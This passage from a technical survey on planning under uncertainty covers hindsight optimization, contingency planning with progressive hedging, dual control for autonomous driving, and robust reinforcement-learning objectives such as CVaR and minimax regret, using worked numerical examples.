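A planner can make this mistake even when no action would reveal extra information. In *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023) study problems such as assigning incoming computing jobs to machines. They assume that the agent's actions don't affect the inputs, such as which jobs arrive, and that the agent knows exactly how the system responds and what it rewards. Only the probabilities of future inputs are unknown. The agent eventually sees each input whatever it does, so it has no reason to act just to gather information.

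They also assume that a planner can find the best or nearly the best plan for any complete sequence of inputs. They analyse the stronger form of hindsight optimization from the previous section, which averages the returns of those plans.

In the counterexample, an agent receives three offers in turn and can accept only one. It must decide on each offer before seeing its value. The first offer is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the other two anywhere between 0 and 0.9. Their average values are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.45, so the agent should accept the first.

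Hindsight optimization rejects the first offer. For each possible future, the planner assumes that the agent will accept the larger of the two remaining offers, which is worth 0.6 on average. But the agent must accept one of them blind, so it gets 0.45 on average, 0.05 less than if it had accepted the first offer. If the three-step problem repeats for T steps, the total loss is T/60.

Sinclair and colleagues also prove an upper limit on this loss. Write Q† for the hindsight score, Q* for the true value of an action followed by the best possible policy, a† for the action that hindsight optimization chooses and a* for the best action. The *hindsight bias* in a state is

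$$\Delta=\big[Q^{\dagger}(a^{\dagger})-Q^{*}(a^{\dagger})\big]-\big[Q^{\dagger}(a^{*})-Q^{*}(a^{*})\big]$$

Δ is how much the planner overrates the action it chooses, minus how much it overrates the best one. The total expected loss is at most the sum of Δ over the states the agent visits. With the three offers, the planner overrates rejecting the first by 0.15 and doesn't overrate accepting it, so the loss is at most 0.15. The true loss is 0.05.

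If the planner overrates every action by the same amount, the errors cancel and there is no loss. This helps explain why hindsight optimization often works well despite its optimism. Sinclair and colleagues show that in many resource problems, including packing randomly arriving items into bins, its total loss stays constant however long the task is. In a simulated hiring problem, where the agent had to accept or reject each candidate on the spot, hindsight optimization came within 3% of the best possible return for 5, 10 and 100 candidates, and in an airline booking problem it came within 5%. Simple greedy rules fell short by 19% to 33% across the two problems.

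### An upper limit on any policy's return

In most real problems, nobody knows the best possible return, so a designer can't directly calculate how much an ensemble loses. But the experts provide an upper limit. Run each expert in its own scenario and average the returns according to the belief:

$$U(b)=\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)V_{\phi}$$

By the inequality in the first section, no policy can return more than U on average, so the gap between U and the ensemble's average return is the most that any other policy could add. At the wall, U is 10 and following the most probable expert returns −45 on average, so another policy could add at most 55. The best policy returns 9, a gain of 54.

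The gap has two parts. With V* for the best return without knowing the scenario and V^ens for the ensemble's return,

$$U-V^{\text{ens}}=(U-V^{*})+(V^{*}-V^{\text{ens}})$$

The first part is the loss from not knowing the scenario, which is 1 point at the wall, and no policy can avoid it. The second is the loss that a better policy could recover. The gap can therefore be large even when no better policy exists. For example, when fog is too thick for looking to help, a vehicle that takes the detour is 8 points below the limit and can't do any better.

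The designer can estimate how much of the gap is recoverable by trying simple policies, because the return of any policy the agent can carry out is a lower bound on V*. The detour returns 2, which is 47 more than the ensemble, so the ensemble's avoidable loss is between 47 and 55. The designer can work this out without solving the belief problem or even considering the option to look.

QMDP's scores can tighten the upper limit on V*. Each score is at least the true value of its action, so the highest is at least V*. At the wall, the highest score is 9.5, for waiting, which reduces the largest possible gain from 55 to 54.5.

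A small gap is more conclusive, because it leaves little for any other policy to gain. In an example from Sinclair and colleagues, a sailor has to choose between two routes before knowing the wind:

| Wind | Probability | Duration of route 1 | Duration of route 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.49 | 100 | 1 |
| West | 0.51 | 50 | 51 |
| Average | | 74.5 | 26.5 |

A sailor who knew the wind in advance would average 0.49 × 1 + 0.51 × 50, or about 26.0 units of time. Always taking route 2 averages 26.5, so even a perfect forecast could save only about 0.5. Following the most probable expert averages 74.5, because a west wind is slightly more probable and the expert for it recommends route 1 to save one unit of time. The other expert recommends route 2, which is the better choice, but the ensemble doesn't follow that expert.

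The weighted average of the experts' returns is an upper limit only if each expert is optimal for its scenario and the weights match how often each scenario occurs. Lee and colleagues' maze experts are imperfect, so a better planner could beat them even in a known maze, and the average of their returns might be too low to serve as a limit. If the returns come from simulation, the designer should run the experts and the ensemble on the same sampled scenarios, so that an unusually easy or hard sample affects both.

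### A look that is sometimes wrong

So far, looking at the wall has always revealed the gap. Suppose instead that each look indicates the correct side 85% of the time and that errors are independent. After one look, going to the indicated side has an expected return of −6.5, as in the tiger problem, or −7.5 including the penalty for the look. Looking once and then taking the detour returns 2 − 1 = 1, whatever the vehicle sees. Both are worse than taking the detour immediately, so a planner that considers only one look wouldn't look at all.

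Two looks change the answer. They agree on the correct side with probability 0.85² = 0.7225 and on the wrong side with probability 0.15² = 0.0225. They disagree with probability 0.255. If the vehicle goes when they agree and takes the detour when they disagree, its expected return is

$$0.7225\times10-0.0225\times100+0.255\times2-2\approx3.5$$

This is better than the detour's 2, although neither look would be worth its penalty alone. One look can't raise the vehicle's confidence enough for it to go, so it doesn't change the decision.

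The best policy is to keep looking until one side leads by three votes, which takes 4.2 looks on average and returns about 5.2. A lead of two was enough in the tiger problem because opening a door starts a new round, so each extra listen delays later rewards. At the wall, the episode ends once the vehicle goes, so there are no later rewards to delay. The upper limit is still 10 because the experts are given the gap's location. The loss from not knowing that location has therefore risen from 1 to about 4.8. The detour falls 8 points below the limit, but the best policy would recover only about 3.2 of them.

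QMDP scores looking at 9 here, the same as it would score a perfect look. If the vehicle can't wait, QMDP keeps looking until going scores more than 9, which also happens at a lead of three, so it matches the best policy by coincidence. With a camera that was right only 51% of the time, QMDP would still score each look at 9 and would look about 5,800 times on average before going. The vehicle would lose about 5,800 points, when it could have gained 2 by taking the detour at the start.

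### When a belief planner runs out of time

A planner that searches over future beliefs can value information correctly, but it may need a lot of computation to do so. Pokharel (2024), in *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments*, examines POMCP, a widely used planner that builds a tree of possible actions and observations by simulating many futures. At each branch, it simulates the action with the highest value of

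$$Q(b,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(b)}{N(b,a)}}$$

Here Q(b, a) is the average return so far from taking action a at belief b. N(b) is the number of simulations that have reached b, and N(b, a) is the number of those that then took action a. The second term favours actions that the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets how strongly.

With unlimited time, the planner's estimates become accurate and it gathers information whenever that is best. With limited time, its estimates may never reflect the benefit of an early look. The look helps only in simulations that later act on what it revealed, and the number of possible action sequences in between grows exponentially with the delay. Until the planner has tried enough of them, the look appears only to lengthen the route, so the formula directs most simulations elsewhere. The tiger problem avoids this difficulty because the reward can come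 within two steps of listening.

Pokharel tested this in a simulated building with two identical corridors. Reaching the goal gives 100, falling into a trap gives −100, and each move gives −1. The goal and trap swap positions between the corridors. A short side passage reveals which corridor the agent is in, at least eight moves before it reaches the goal. The best policy returns 88. Over 100 runs, POMCP never entered the side passage and averaged 4.85, about what an agent would get by guessing. It averaged −36 even when it started one backward step from the revealing spot.

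Pokharel then added a bonus for actions that lead to a large drop in uncertainty somewhere further down the tree. The bonus shrinks as the planner simulates an action more often, so the estimated return gradually comes to matter more. This version averaged 82.35 in the original test and 89.93 from the closer start.

With a longer corridor and side passage, the version with the bonus averaged 52.66, compared with 12.60 for ordinary POMCP and 86 for the best policy. But when Pokharel discounted later rewards, the version with the bonus averaged −0.09 and ordinary POMCP averaged 5.51, which suggests that the bonus version often reached the goal late. Pokharel designed the building to expose POMCP's weakness and tuned both planners for it, so the results don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary tasks.

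## Planning for several scenarios with a shared first step

One approach falls between a full search over future beliefs and an ensemble. It makes a plan for each scenario but requires all the plans to share the same actions until an observation can distinguish the scenarios. This requirement rules out strategy fusion. It is called the *non-anticipativity constraint* in stochastic programming, the branch of optimization that deals with uncertain data.

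Rockafellar and Wets (1987), in *Scenarios and Policy Aggregation in Optimization under Uncertainty*, put the scenarios that look identical at time t into one bundle. Write x_{φ,t} for the decision at time t in the plan for scenario φ, and f_φ for the cost of that plan. The problem is then

$$\min_{x}\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)f_{\phi}(x_{\phi})\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{\phi,t}=x_{\phi',t}\ \text{ if }\phi\text{ and }\phi'\text{ share a bundle at }t$$

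The solution is a tree with a shared trunk and one branch per scenario. Autonomous driving researchers call it a *contingency plan*. In the simplest version, all the branches leave the trunk at the same time, t_b. *RACP* (2024), a planner for autonomous cars, minimizes the cost of the trunk up to t_b plus the probability-weighted average cost of the branches. The trunk therefore has to end in a state from which every likely branch can still have a low cost.

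Planning with a tree is easier than solving the full belief problem because the plan is allowed to branch only once or a few times. If the tree included every possible observation at every step, the two problems would be the same.

### The wall without a look

In a variant of the wall example, a slow approach replaces the look action. It has a penalty of 3 and brings the gap into view, so the vehicle can then drive through for a reward of 10. The best contingency plan has the slow approach as its trunk, with one branch through the left gap and one through the right, and it returns 7.

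| First action | Best plan with a shared start | QMDP score |
|---|---|---|
| Go left or right | −45 | −45 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Slow approach | 7 | 7 |

Neither expert would recommend approaching, just as neither would recommend looking. Committing to one side is better than approaching only if that side's probability is above 107/110, or about 97.3%.

The two columns differ only for waiting. Waiting reveals nothing, so the constraint requires the plans to share their next action too. The best shared action is to approach, which gives a total of 6.5. QMDP is in effect a contingency plan whose trunk is always one step long, even when that step reveals nothing, so it would still wait forever.

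### Progressive hedging

The constraint links the scenarios, so the designer can no longer solve them one at a time, and the joint problem may be much larger than any single one. Rockafellar and Wets's paper, which appeared as a journal article in 1991, introduced *progressive hedging* to get around this. For a single shared action x, it works as follows:

1. Solve each scenario alone.
2. Average the resulting actions according to the belief. Call the average x̄.
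3. Solve each scenario again with two extra terms, a price w_φ on the action and a penalty for moving away from the average:

$$\min_{x}\; f_{\phi}(x)+w_{\phi}x+\frac{r}{2}(x-\bar{x})^2$$

4. Compute the new average, add r(x_φ − x̄) to each scenario's price, and return to step 3.

The multiplier for a scenario rises while its action stays above the average and falls while its action stays below, so the planners' actions gradually move closer together.

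Take the earlier problem of matching a hidden target t, which is −1 or +1 with equal probability, at a cost of (u − t)². Solved alone, the scenarios give −1 and +1, and the average is 0. Let r be 2 and set the starting prices to r times the first disagreement, which makes them −2 and +2. The planner for the target +1 now minimizes

$$(u-1)^2+2u+u^2=2u^2+1$$

The planner for −1 gets the same expression, so both choose 0 after one update. Rockafellar and Wets suggest starting with prices of zero. That also works, but the disagreement then only halves each round, from ±1 to ±0.5 to ±0.25.

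The plain average was correct in this example, but it is wrong if missing the target +1 costs three times as much. The experts' actions are still −1 and +1, so their average is still 0, which has an expected cost of 2. The best action is 0.5, with an expected cost of 1.5. With the same r and the same rule for the starting prices, progressive hedging produces averages of 0, 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on, approaching 0.5.

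Rockafellar and Wets interpret the final prices as the price of hindsight, which is what the agent would have to pay to change its decision after learning the scenario. The value of information, by contrast, concerns an observation made before the decision. In the first example, the price is 2 per unit. If the agent chose 0 and then learned that the target was +1, it would save 1 by switching to +1 but pay 2 to do so, so it has no reason to switch.

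### Why an obstacle can prevent agreement

Progressive hedging has a guarantee for *convex* problems, where the cost has no separate valleys and any point between two allowed decisions is also allowed. Rockafellar and Wets proved that if optimal actions and prices exist, each round brings the averages and prices, taken together, closer to a solution. If the costs are also linear or quadratic, the constraints are linear, and the solution is unique, then the distance to it shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round.

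An obstacle makes the problem nonconvex, because the vehicle can pass on either side but not through the middle. Suppose a tree blocks every position between −1 and +1, the two scenarios have targets at −1.5 and +1.5, and the cost is again the squared distance. With r = 2 and starting prices of zero, each planner chooses the edge of the tree on its own side for the first two rounds. By then the prices are high enough that both planners switch to the opposite edges. The next update lowers the prices, so they switch back, and they keep switching every round. The average is always 0, the middle of the tree, although either edge would have been an acceptable common choice.

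For nonconvex problems, Rockafellar and Wets prove only that if the method converges, and each planner has found a solution that is best within some fixed distance, the result satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum. A plan that is only locally good can also satisfy these conditions. In the tree example, a designer can solve the problem once with both planners restricted to the left and once with both restricted to the right, then keep the better plan. Each problem is convex, but the number of combinations doubles with every further obstacle.

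### Contingency plans for driving

Planners for cars usually optimize the trunk and the branches together. *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) describes a planner that optimizes several smooth paths at once in real time, using quickly computed upper bounds on collision probability. In simulation, it could drive more aggressively than a planner that used a single path, without being less safe overall.

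When several other cars each have several possible manoeuvres, the plan soon has too many branches. In *Clustering obstacle predictions to improve contingency planning for autonomous road vehicles*, Hardy and Campbell (2011) grouped the predictions to limit the number of paths the planner needs.

In *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control*, Chen, Rosolia and colleagues (2021) combined contingency planning with model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first action and then plans again. In their overtaking test, the other car could keep its speed, slow down or move into the planning car's lane. The tree of scenarios branched twice, eight time steps apart, which gave nine possible endings. Branching at each of the 16 steps would have given about 43 million. The solver needed less than 100 milliseconds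 per plan, and less than 80 milliseconds in a merging test with two manoeuvres and one branching point.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran a planner that had to find a single path avoiding everything the other car might do, and it stayed stuck behind that car. The branching planner edged forward, calculated after 2.5 seconds that a lane change had become very unlikely, and overtook. In its model, its own car's position affected how likely the other driver was to move over. The planner made no use of past observations, so it was not edging forward to find out what the other driver intended. These were example runs without collision rates, so they show that the planner can drive less cautiously but not how safe it is.

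Chen and colleagues also tested the method on a real four-legged robot that had to get past a remote-controlled robot. It planned to walk straight on if the other robot stopped and to step aside if the other robot kept coming. They noted that the solver could get stuck in a locally good plan and that branching at fixed intervals may be unrealistic.

### When the plan should branch

*Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) warns that a plan that branches too early may commit the car to the wrong branch while it is still uncertain. The method calculates the latest time at which the car could still reach every route it is considering, and delays branching until then. That time depends on the car's speed and steering, but when the car gets the information it needs depends on its sensors and on the other drivers. If the car has to choose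 a side 8 metres before the wall but can't see the gap until it is 5 metres away, delaying the choice doesn't help, and the car has to slow down earlier or take the detour.

Many planners set the branching time in advance. *CoPlanner* (2025), for example, samples several short-term trajectories and, for each one, several longer futures in which the car follows that trajectory until the branching time. This lets the plan hedge by keeping the car's options open. But if the branching time is the same whatever the car does, the planner won't choose actions in order to get information sooner.

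The wall example shows why. Suppose the planner assumes that the gap will come into view after k steps, whatever the vehicle does. Waiting until then scores 10 − 0.5k. Using one of those steps for the slow approach scores 7.5 − 0.5k, which is 2.5 less, so the planner never approaches. It waits if k is below 16 and takes the detour if k is above 16. If waiting doesn't reveal the gap and the planner restarts the count each time it replans, a vehicle that starts waiting will wait forever.

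To choose actions that gather information, a planner needs a model of how its actions affect what it will observe. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, built such a model for road users hidden behind large vehicles. For each position the car might reach, their planner calculates which areas would be in view and where hidden traffic could still be. One part of the plan follows the most likely course of events, in which nobody emerges, and another keeps a safe response available in case somebody does. Because the planner accounts for the better view it will have a moment later, it doesn't have to brake for every blind spot. It controls only the car's speed, so it can't steer the car sideways to see past a truck. Its safety guarantee covers hidden road users who obey the traffic rules, and it assumes that the car correctly detects everything in view.

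### Dual control

To find out whether another driver is willing to give way, the car may have to do something that makes willing and unwilling drivers react differently, because a better view doesn't reveal willingness. Control engineers call it *dual control* when a controller's actions both move the system and reduce uncertainty about it. Finding the exact solution means solving the Bellman equation over beliefs from the first section, which is too hard for most driving problems.

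*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) approximates the Bayes-optimal policy with a tree in which the robot's planned actions affect the branches. At each branching point, the planner samples possible human reactions and updates the belief for each one. If an action would make an attentive driver brake and a distracted one continue, the belief becomes more certain on both branches, and the planner can choose different later actions on each. If both drivers would react the same way, the belief doesn't change. Like the Bayes-optimal policy, the planner therefore needs no separate bonus for gathering information.

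Hu and Fisac tested their planner in simulated traffic with a human-driven car whose attentiveness and preferred lane were hidden. They ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner. Their planner gave a better trade-off between collisions and driving cost than planners that didn't deliberately reduce uncertainty. A planner with a tuned information bonus also kept collisions low, but had higher driving costs. Even at its least cautious setting, Hu and Fisac's planner collided in fewer than 15% of trials. That rate would be far too high on a real road, although the scenarios were difficult and the planner penalized collisions heavily instead of ruling them out.

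In one trial, the robot car approached along the middle of the road, which helped it work out the other driver's preferred lane. When that preference changed after six seconds, the robot car turned sharply and avoided a crash. It collided when controlled by any of the three planners without dual control. In another trial, the robot car overtook within six seconds with dual control, but with one of the other three planners it was still behind the other car after ten seconds because it never discovered that the driver would make room.

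Dual control added substantial computation. With one human in the scene, Hu and Fisac's planner took 0.478 seconds per time step, compared with 0.184 for a similar tree without dual control. With three humans, the times were 4.03 and 1.37 seconds. Each simulated time step lasted 0.2 seconds, so the dual version was too slow for real-time use even with one human, at least in this implementation, which ran in MATLAB on a desktop computer. The planner with the information bonus took about as long, so leaving out the bonus didn't increase computation time.

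To limit the tree's growth, Hu and Fisac let it branch for only the first few steps. After that, each branch continues without new observations, so the planner does not account for anything it would learn later. In their illustration, the tree branches for two steps and continues for four more. A planner using that tree would miss the side passage in Pokharel's building if the revealing spot were more than two steps away. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) also uses a two-phase tree to limit growth.

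## Robust training when scenarios need different behaviour

The planners in the previous section do most of their computing while the agent is moving. A designer can instead shift that work into a simulator beforehand by drawing a scenario, letting a policy act in it, adjusting the policy, and repeating this many thousands of times. The result is a neural network that turns its input into an action almost instantly. How well it copes with unknown scenarios depends on the score that training improves and on what the policy receives as input. These two factors are easy to confuse because the best-known comparison changed both at once.

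### Four ways to score a policy

As before, V is the expected return of policy π in scenario φ, and b gives the probability of each scenario at the start of the episode. *Domain randomization* means training on scenarios drawn at random, which maximizes the average return:

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)V^{\pi}_{\phi}$$

The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes this quantity. If a policy trained by domain randomization does worse, either its input lacks information it needs or training got stuck at a mediocre solution.

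*Worst-case return* is the robust objective from the first section:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\phi}V^{\pi}_{\phi}$$

*Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, lies between the two. It is the mean of the worst fraction ε of returns. With q_u for the return that marks off the lowest fraction u of outcomes,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\varepsilon}=\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\int_{0}^{\varepsilon}q_u\,du$$

Setting ε to 1 gives the ordinary average, and shrinking it toward zero approaches the worst case.

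*Minimax regret* compares the policy with an agent that knows the scenario. The regret in a scenario is the best possible return there minus the policy's return, and the aim is to make the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\phi}\big[V_{\phi}-V^{\pi}_{\phi}\big]$$

The clairvoyant experts' returns can serve as estimates of V_φ, as they did for the upper limit in the third section. But if an expert is weak, the estimated regret in its scenario is too small, and training gives that scenario too little weight.

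### The four scores at the wall

Suppose looking and waiting are unavailable, and the gap is on the left with probability 0.95. Going left returns 4.5 on average and the detour returns 2, so domain randomization produces a policy that goes left. But 5% of those runs end in a crash. The worst tenth of runs is therefore half crashes, which return −100, and half successes, which return 10, for a mean of −45. The worst tenth of detour runs still averages 2, so training with CVaR at ε = 0.1 produces a policy that takes the detour.

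For any ε of at least 0.05, the CVaR of going left is 10 − 5.5/ε, which exceeds 2 only when ε is above about 0.69. A designer who wants mild caution and sets ε to 0.5 therefore gets the same detour as one who sets it to 0.1.

If the vehicle is again allowed to look first, doing so returns 9 whichever side the gap is on. Its average, worst case and CVaR are therefore all 9, and its largest regret is 1. At a 50:50 belief, no policy can improve on any of these numbers. The best possible average is 9, and neither the worst case nor the CVaR can be higher than the average. The largest regret can't be smaller than the average regret, which is at least 10 − 9 = 1. So all four scores lead to the same information-gathering action, looking first.

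They differ when one scenario is bad whatever the agent does. Suppose there is a third scenario, a landslide, in which the vehicle's best option is to freeze on the spot. In a landslide, freezing returns −150 and every other way of ending the episode returns −200. Freezing returns 0 in the other two scenarios. Looking reveals which of the three scenarios holds.

| Policy | Gap on the left | Gap on the right | Landslide | Worst return | Largest regret |
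|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at once | 0 | 0 | −150 | −150 | 10 |
| Look, then act | 9 | 9 | −151 | −151 | 1 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | −200 | −200 | 50 |

If the objective is worst-case return, the vehicle freezes at once. It loses 9 points in each ordinary scenario to save one point in the landslide, and would do so even if landslides happened once in a million trips. Looking has a higher average return than freezing unless the probability of a landslide is above 90%. Under CVaR at ε = 0.1, freezing is better once that probability passes 9%, because the landslide then makes up nearly all of the worst 10% of outcomes.

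Minimax regret leads to looking because it subtracts the 150 points that no policy could have saved. This subtraction also has a drawback. If looking had a penalty of 9 instead of 1, its largest regret would be 9, still below the 10 for freezing, but its return in a landslide would be −159, compared with −150 for freezing. If a return below −150 means that someone gets hurt, the designer may well prefer the vehicle that freezes.

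Worst-case return also depends heavily on the units of reward. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2025) consider several experts who each model the same problem as a POMDP (an MDP whose state is partly hidden). If one expert uses larger rewards than the others, the robust policy may be biased toward that expert's model, so the experts must first agree on a scale. Bovy and colleagues optimize the worst case, but they point to research on *unsupervised environment design* for gradient-based methods that train policies to minimize regret.

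### How EPOpt trains for the worst tenth

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, presented a simple way to train a neural network for CVaR. Their main test was the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward as fast as it can. The unknown scenario was a set of four physical parameters: the mass of the torso, the friction of the ground, the damping in the foot joint and the inertia of the joints. One round of training goes like this:

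1. Draw 240 sets of parameters from the distribution the designer has chosen.
2. Run the current policy once with each set, for up to 1,000 time steps.
3. Sort the 240 returns and find the cut-off for the worst fraction ε.
4. Throw away every run above the cut-off. With ε = 0.1, 24 runs remain.
5. Update the policy on the remaining runs with TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

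Training was unstable if ε was small from the beginning. Updates on poor runs mostly teach the policy what to avoid, and early on it also needs good runs to find out what hopping looks like. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore kept all the runs for the first 100 rounds and switched to the smaller ε for the last 100. They then tested each policy over a grid of parameter values:

| Training | Mean return | 10th percentile | 5th percentile |
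|---|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 | 352 |
| Random parameters, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,354 | 1,198 |
| Random parameters, ε = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,196 | 984 |
| Random parameters, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 2,848 | 1,618 |
| Random parameters, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 2,633 | 1,662 |

Domain randomization alone (ε = 1) nearly doubles the mean return. Reducing ε to 0.1 lowers the mean by 5% but more than doubles the 10th percentile, which is a good trade for a robot that breaks when it falls. However, the benefit doesn't grow steadily as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.5 the poor results are slightly worse than at ε = 1, and at ε = 0.05 the 10th percentile is lower than at 0.1.

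The objective that Rajeswaran and colleagues write down differs slightly from the loop they run. The objective averages the return within each scenario and then takes the worst scenarios, whereas the loop runs each scenario once and sorts the individual runs. An unlucky run in an easy scenario therefore counts the same as a typical run in a hard one. Suppose the vehicle at the wall can only go left or right, and the belief is 50:50. Tossing a coin has an expected return of −45 in each scenario, while always going left returns −100 in one of them, so the coin toss is much better under the written objective with ε = 0.1. When the runs are sorted individually, the worst tenth is −100 for both policies. This probably matters less for the hopper, where chance enters mainly through the starting position and small random variations in the policy's actions.

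EPOpt also has a second stage, which updates the distribution of parameters after each episode on the target system and then trains again. In a test where the true mass and friction were far from the initial guess, this gave a good policy after 11 episodes, while TRPO starting from scratch would have needed more than 20,000. But this learning happens between episodes. Within an episode the network receives only the current state, so in the one-shot setting it can't use earlier observations to adjust its behaviour.

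### Giving the policy the belief

Bayesian Policy Optimization (BPO) produced the full-belief policy that did well on the tiger problem in the first section. It adds a Bayes filter to an ordinary training loop. In each round, the simulator draws scenarios and runs the current policy in them. After every step, the filter updates the belief, and the network receives both the state and the belief. BPO tracks the belief only along the simulated paths, so it doesn't branch over everything that might happen, as a tree search does. However, it guarantees only a locally good policy.

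The belief can be a long list of numbers because the designer has to divide a continuous parameter into intervals, as for the cart and pole. To keep the belief from outweighing the state, Lee and colleagues compress the two to the same size with separate sets of layers, called encoders. A third set of layers turns the compressed inputs into an action, and training adjusts all three sets together.

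Lee and colleagues compared BPO with EPOpt and with UP-MLE, a policy that receives the state and the most likely scenario. They adapted UP-MLE from an earlier method that trains a separate network to guess the scenario, replacing that network with the Bayes filter that BPO uses. UP-MLE and BPO therefore differ mainly in whether the policy receives one scenario or the probabilities of all the scenarios. They also ran BPO without its encoders. All the methods used TRPO for the updates.

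| Task | BPO | BPO without encoders | EPOpt | UP-MLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 17.9 | 15.8 | −19.9 | −9.8 |
| LightDark | −166.7 | −867.9 | −1,891.2 | −745.9 |
| Chain, 10 intervals | 374.0 | 355.2 | 267.9 | 378.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 115.6 | 109.1 | 107.0 | 108.9 |
| Swimmer | 36.0 | 36.9 | 27.9 | 37.6 |
| Ant | 117.0 | 115.9 | 112.5 | 111.7 |

In LightDark, an agent knows where its goal is but not exactly where it is. Its position readings are most accurate near a light, which is away from the goal. Ending up in the wrong place carries a large penalty, so accuracy is valuable. BPO first moved toward the light and then turned back to the goal, while EPOpt and UP-MLE headed straight for the goal. Without the encoders, the policy with the full belief did worse than UP-MLE, so the belief alone doesn't account for BPO's result.

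The last three tasks involve locomotion in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with the lengths of some of the robot's body segments varying by up to 20%. Most of the differences between the methods' returns are small. On Ant, even a policy that TRPO trained only on the average body returned 116.5. The exceptions are EPOpt on Swimmer and the average-body policy on HalfCheetah, which returned only 64.3. Lee and colleagues say the differences are mostly small because the robots don't need any special action to learn about their bodies, and because the belief settles on one scenario within a few steps, after which the most likely scenario contains nearly all the information in the full belief.

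All of these numbers come from the best of several training runs for each method. The published confidence intervals cover variation in the best policy's return but not variation between training runs. Lee and colleagues attribute BPO's slight deficit on Swimmer largely to random seeds, so its slight lead on HalfCheetah is also weak evidence of a real difference. The gaps on Tiger and LightDark are more meaningful because the methods visibly behaved differently on those tasks.

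### Memory or objective?

The Tiger result looks like strong evidence against robust training. Lee and colleagues say that EPOpt always listens because it sees only the most recent observation, learns that opening doors is risky and expects the worst case. EPOpt's score is consistent with this explanation, since listening at all 100 steps, with a discount of 0.95 per step, returns −19.9.

But the policy's limited input is enough to explain this, even without the worst-case objective. As the first section showed, opening the indicated door after a single sound is worse than listening again. A policy that receives only the latest sound never has more evidence than that, so listening forever is also the best it can do *on average*. Domain randomization with the same input should have ended at −19.9 too.

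The opposite change, giving the worst-case policy memory, would help a lot. The two doors are symmetrical, so the Bayes-optimal policy does equally well wherever the tiger starts, and its worst case equals its average. No policy's worst case can be higher than the best average, so the Bayes-optimal policy is also the best worst-case policy. Lee and colleagues give a return of 19.0 for a near-optimal solution, so a worst-case policy with full memory could in principle have returned about that much.

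The same conclusion holds in the wall example. Suppose the vehicle can see the gap only from a bend in the road, and has to drive on for a while before turning left or right. By the time the vehicle turns, a policy that receives only the latest observation no longer has access to what was visible from the bend.

| Training objective, at 50:50 | Latest observation only | Remembers the look |
|---|---|---|
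| Average return | Detour, 2 | Look first, 9 |
| Worst-case return | Detour, 2 | Look first, 9 |

In the Chain task in the table above, scenarios need different behaviour, and memory rather than the objective changes what the agent does. One action moves the agent forward along a chain of states and the other returns it to the start. Each episode has a hidden probability, between 0 and 1, that the actions get swapped. When that probability is above one half, the agent should choose the opposite of the action it wants. Both actions are equally informative, so the agent has no reason to gather information deliberately, but it must remember what happened. EPOpt's return was 267.9, compared with 374.0 for BPO and 378.2 for UP-MLE.

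Performance also depends on what the memory holds. UP-MLE uses every past observation but still does badly on Tiger, for the reason given in the first section. On Chain, BPO with a coarser belief, using three intervals instead of ten, returned only 260.1, no better than EPOpt. This may be because the middle interval then runs from one third to two thirds, and the best button changes within that range.

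In their 2020 paper on residual policies, which the next section covers, Lee and colleagues write that robust methods often fail to recover the very different behaviours that different scenarios need, citing EPOpt and domain randomization. The claim is plausible for those methods as people usually run them, without memory. The 2020 experiments don't test it, however, because they compare the new method only with BPO, UP-MLE and the ensemble. The 2018 experiments did include EPOpt, but they changed the memory and the objective together.

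### When the worst case does suppress looking

The landslide shows that the claim is sometimes right even for a policy with perfect memory. Bovy and colleagues' analysis explains when. They treat worst-case planning as a game in which an opponent picks the starting belief and the agent picks a policy, and show that the two sides of the following equation agree:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\phi}V^{\pi}_{\phi}=\min_{b}\max_{\pi}\sum_{\phi}b(\phi)V^{\pi}_{\phi}$$

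To find the answer from the right side, we compute the best average return for every possible starting belief and find the belief where it is lowest. Once the useful plans are known, this is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. A second linear program gives the probability with which the agent should follow each plan.

A worst-case policy is therefore a best response to the least favourable belief, whatever the designer believes. At the original wall, every belief between about 0.9% and 99.1% is least favourable, because the best average return is 9 within that range and higher outside it. An agent with a belief in that range looks first, so the worst-case policy does too. When the landslide is added to the list of scenarios, the least favourable belief is certainty of a landslide. An agent that is certain has nothing to learn, so the policy freezes without looking and does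 the same thing in all three scenarios. Before using a worst-case objective, a designer can compute the least favourable belief and ask whether it is worth preparing for.

Many robust methods let the worst scenario change at every time step because this makes the equations easier to solve, but it can also suppress looking. At the wall, the gap could jump to the other side as soon as the vehicle had seen it. Looking and then driving would return −101 in the worst case, so the vehicle would take the detour however good its memory was. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that the opponent chooses one scenario at the start and keeps it. Bovy and colleagues and Brice and colleagues make the same assumption. It is natural for a hidden weight or a building's layout, which stay the same for the whole episode.

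### Worst-case policies that work out the scenario

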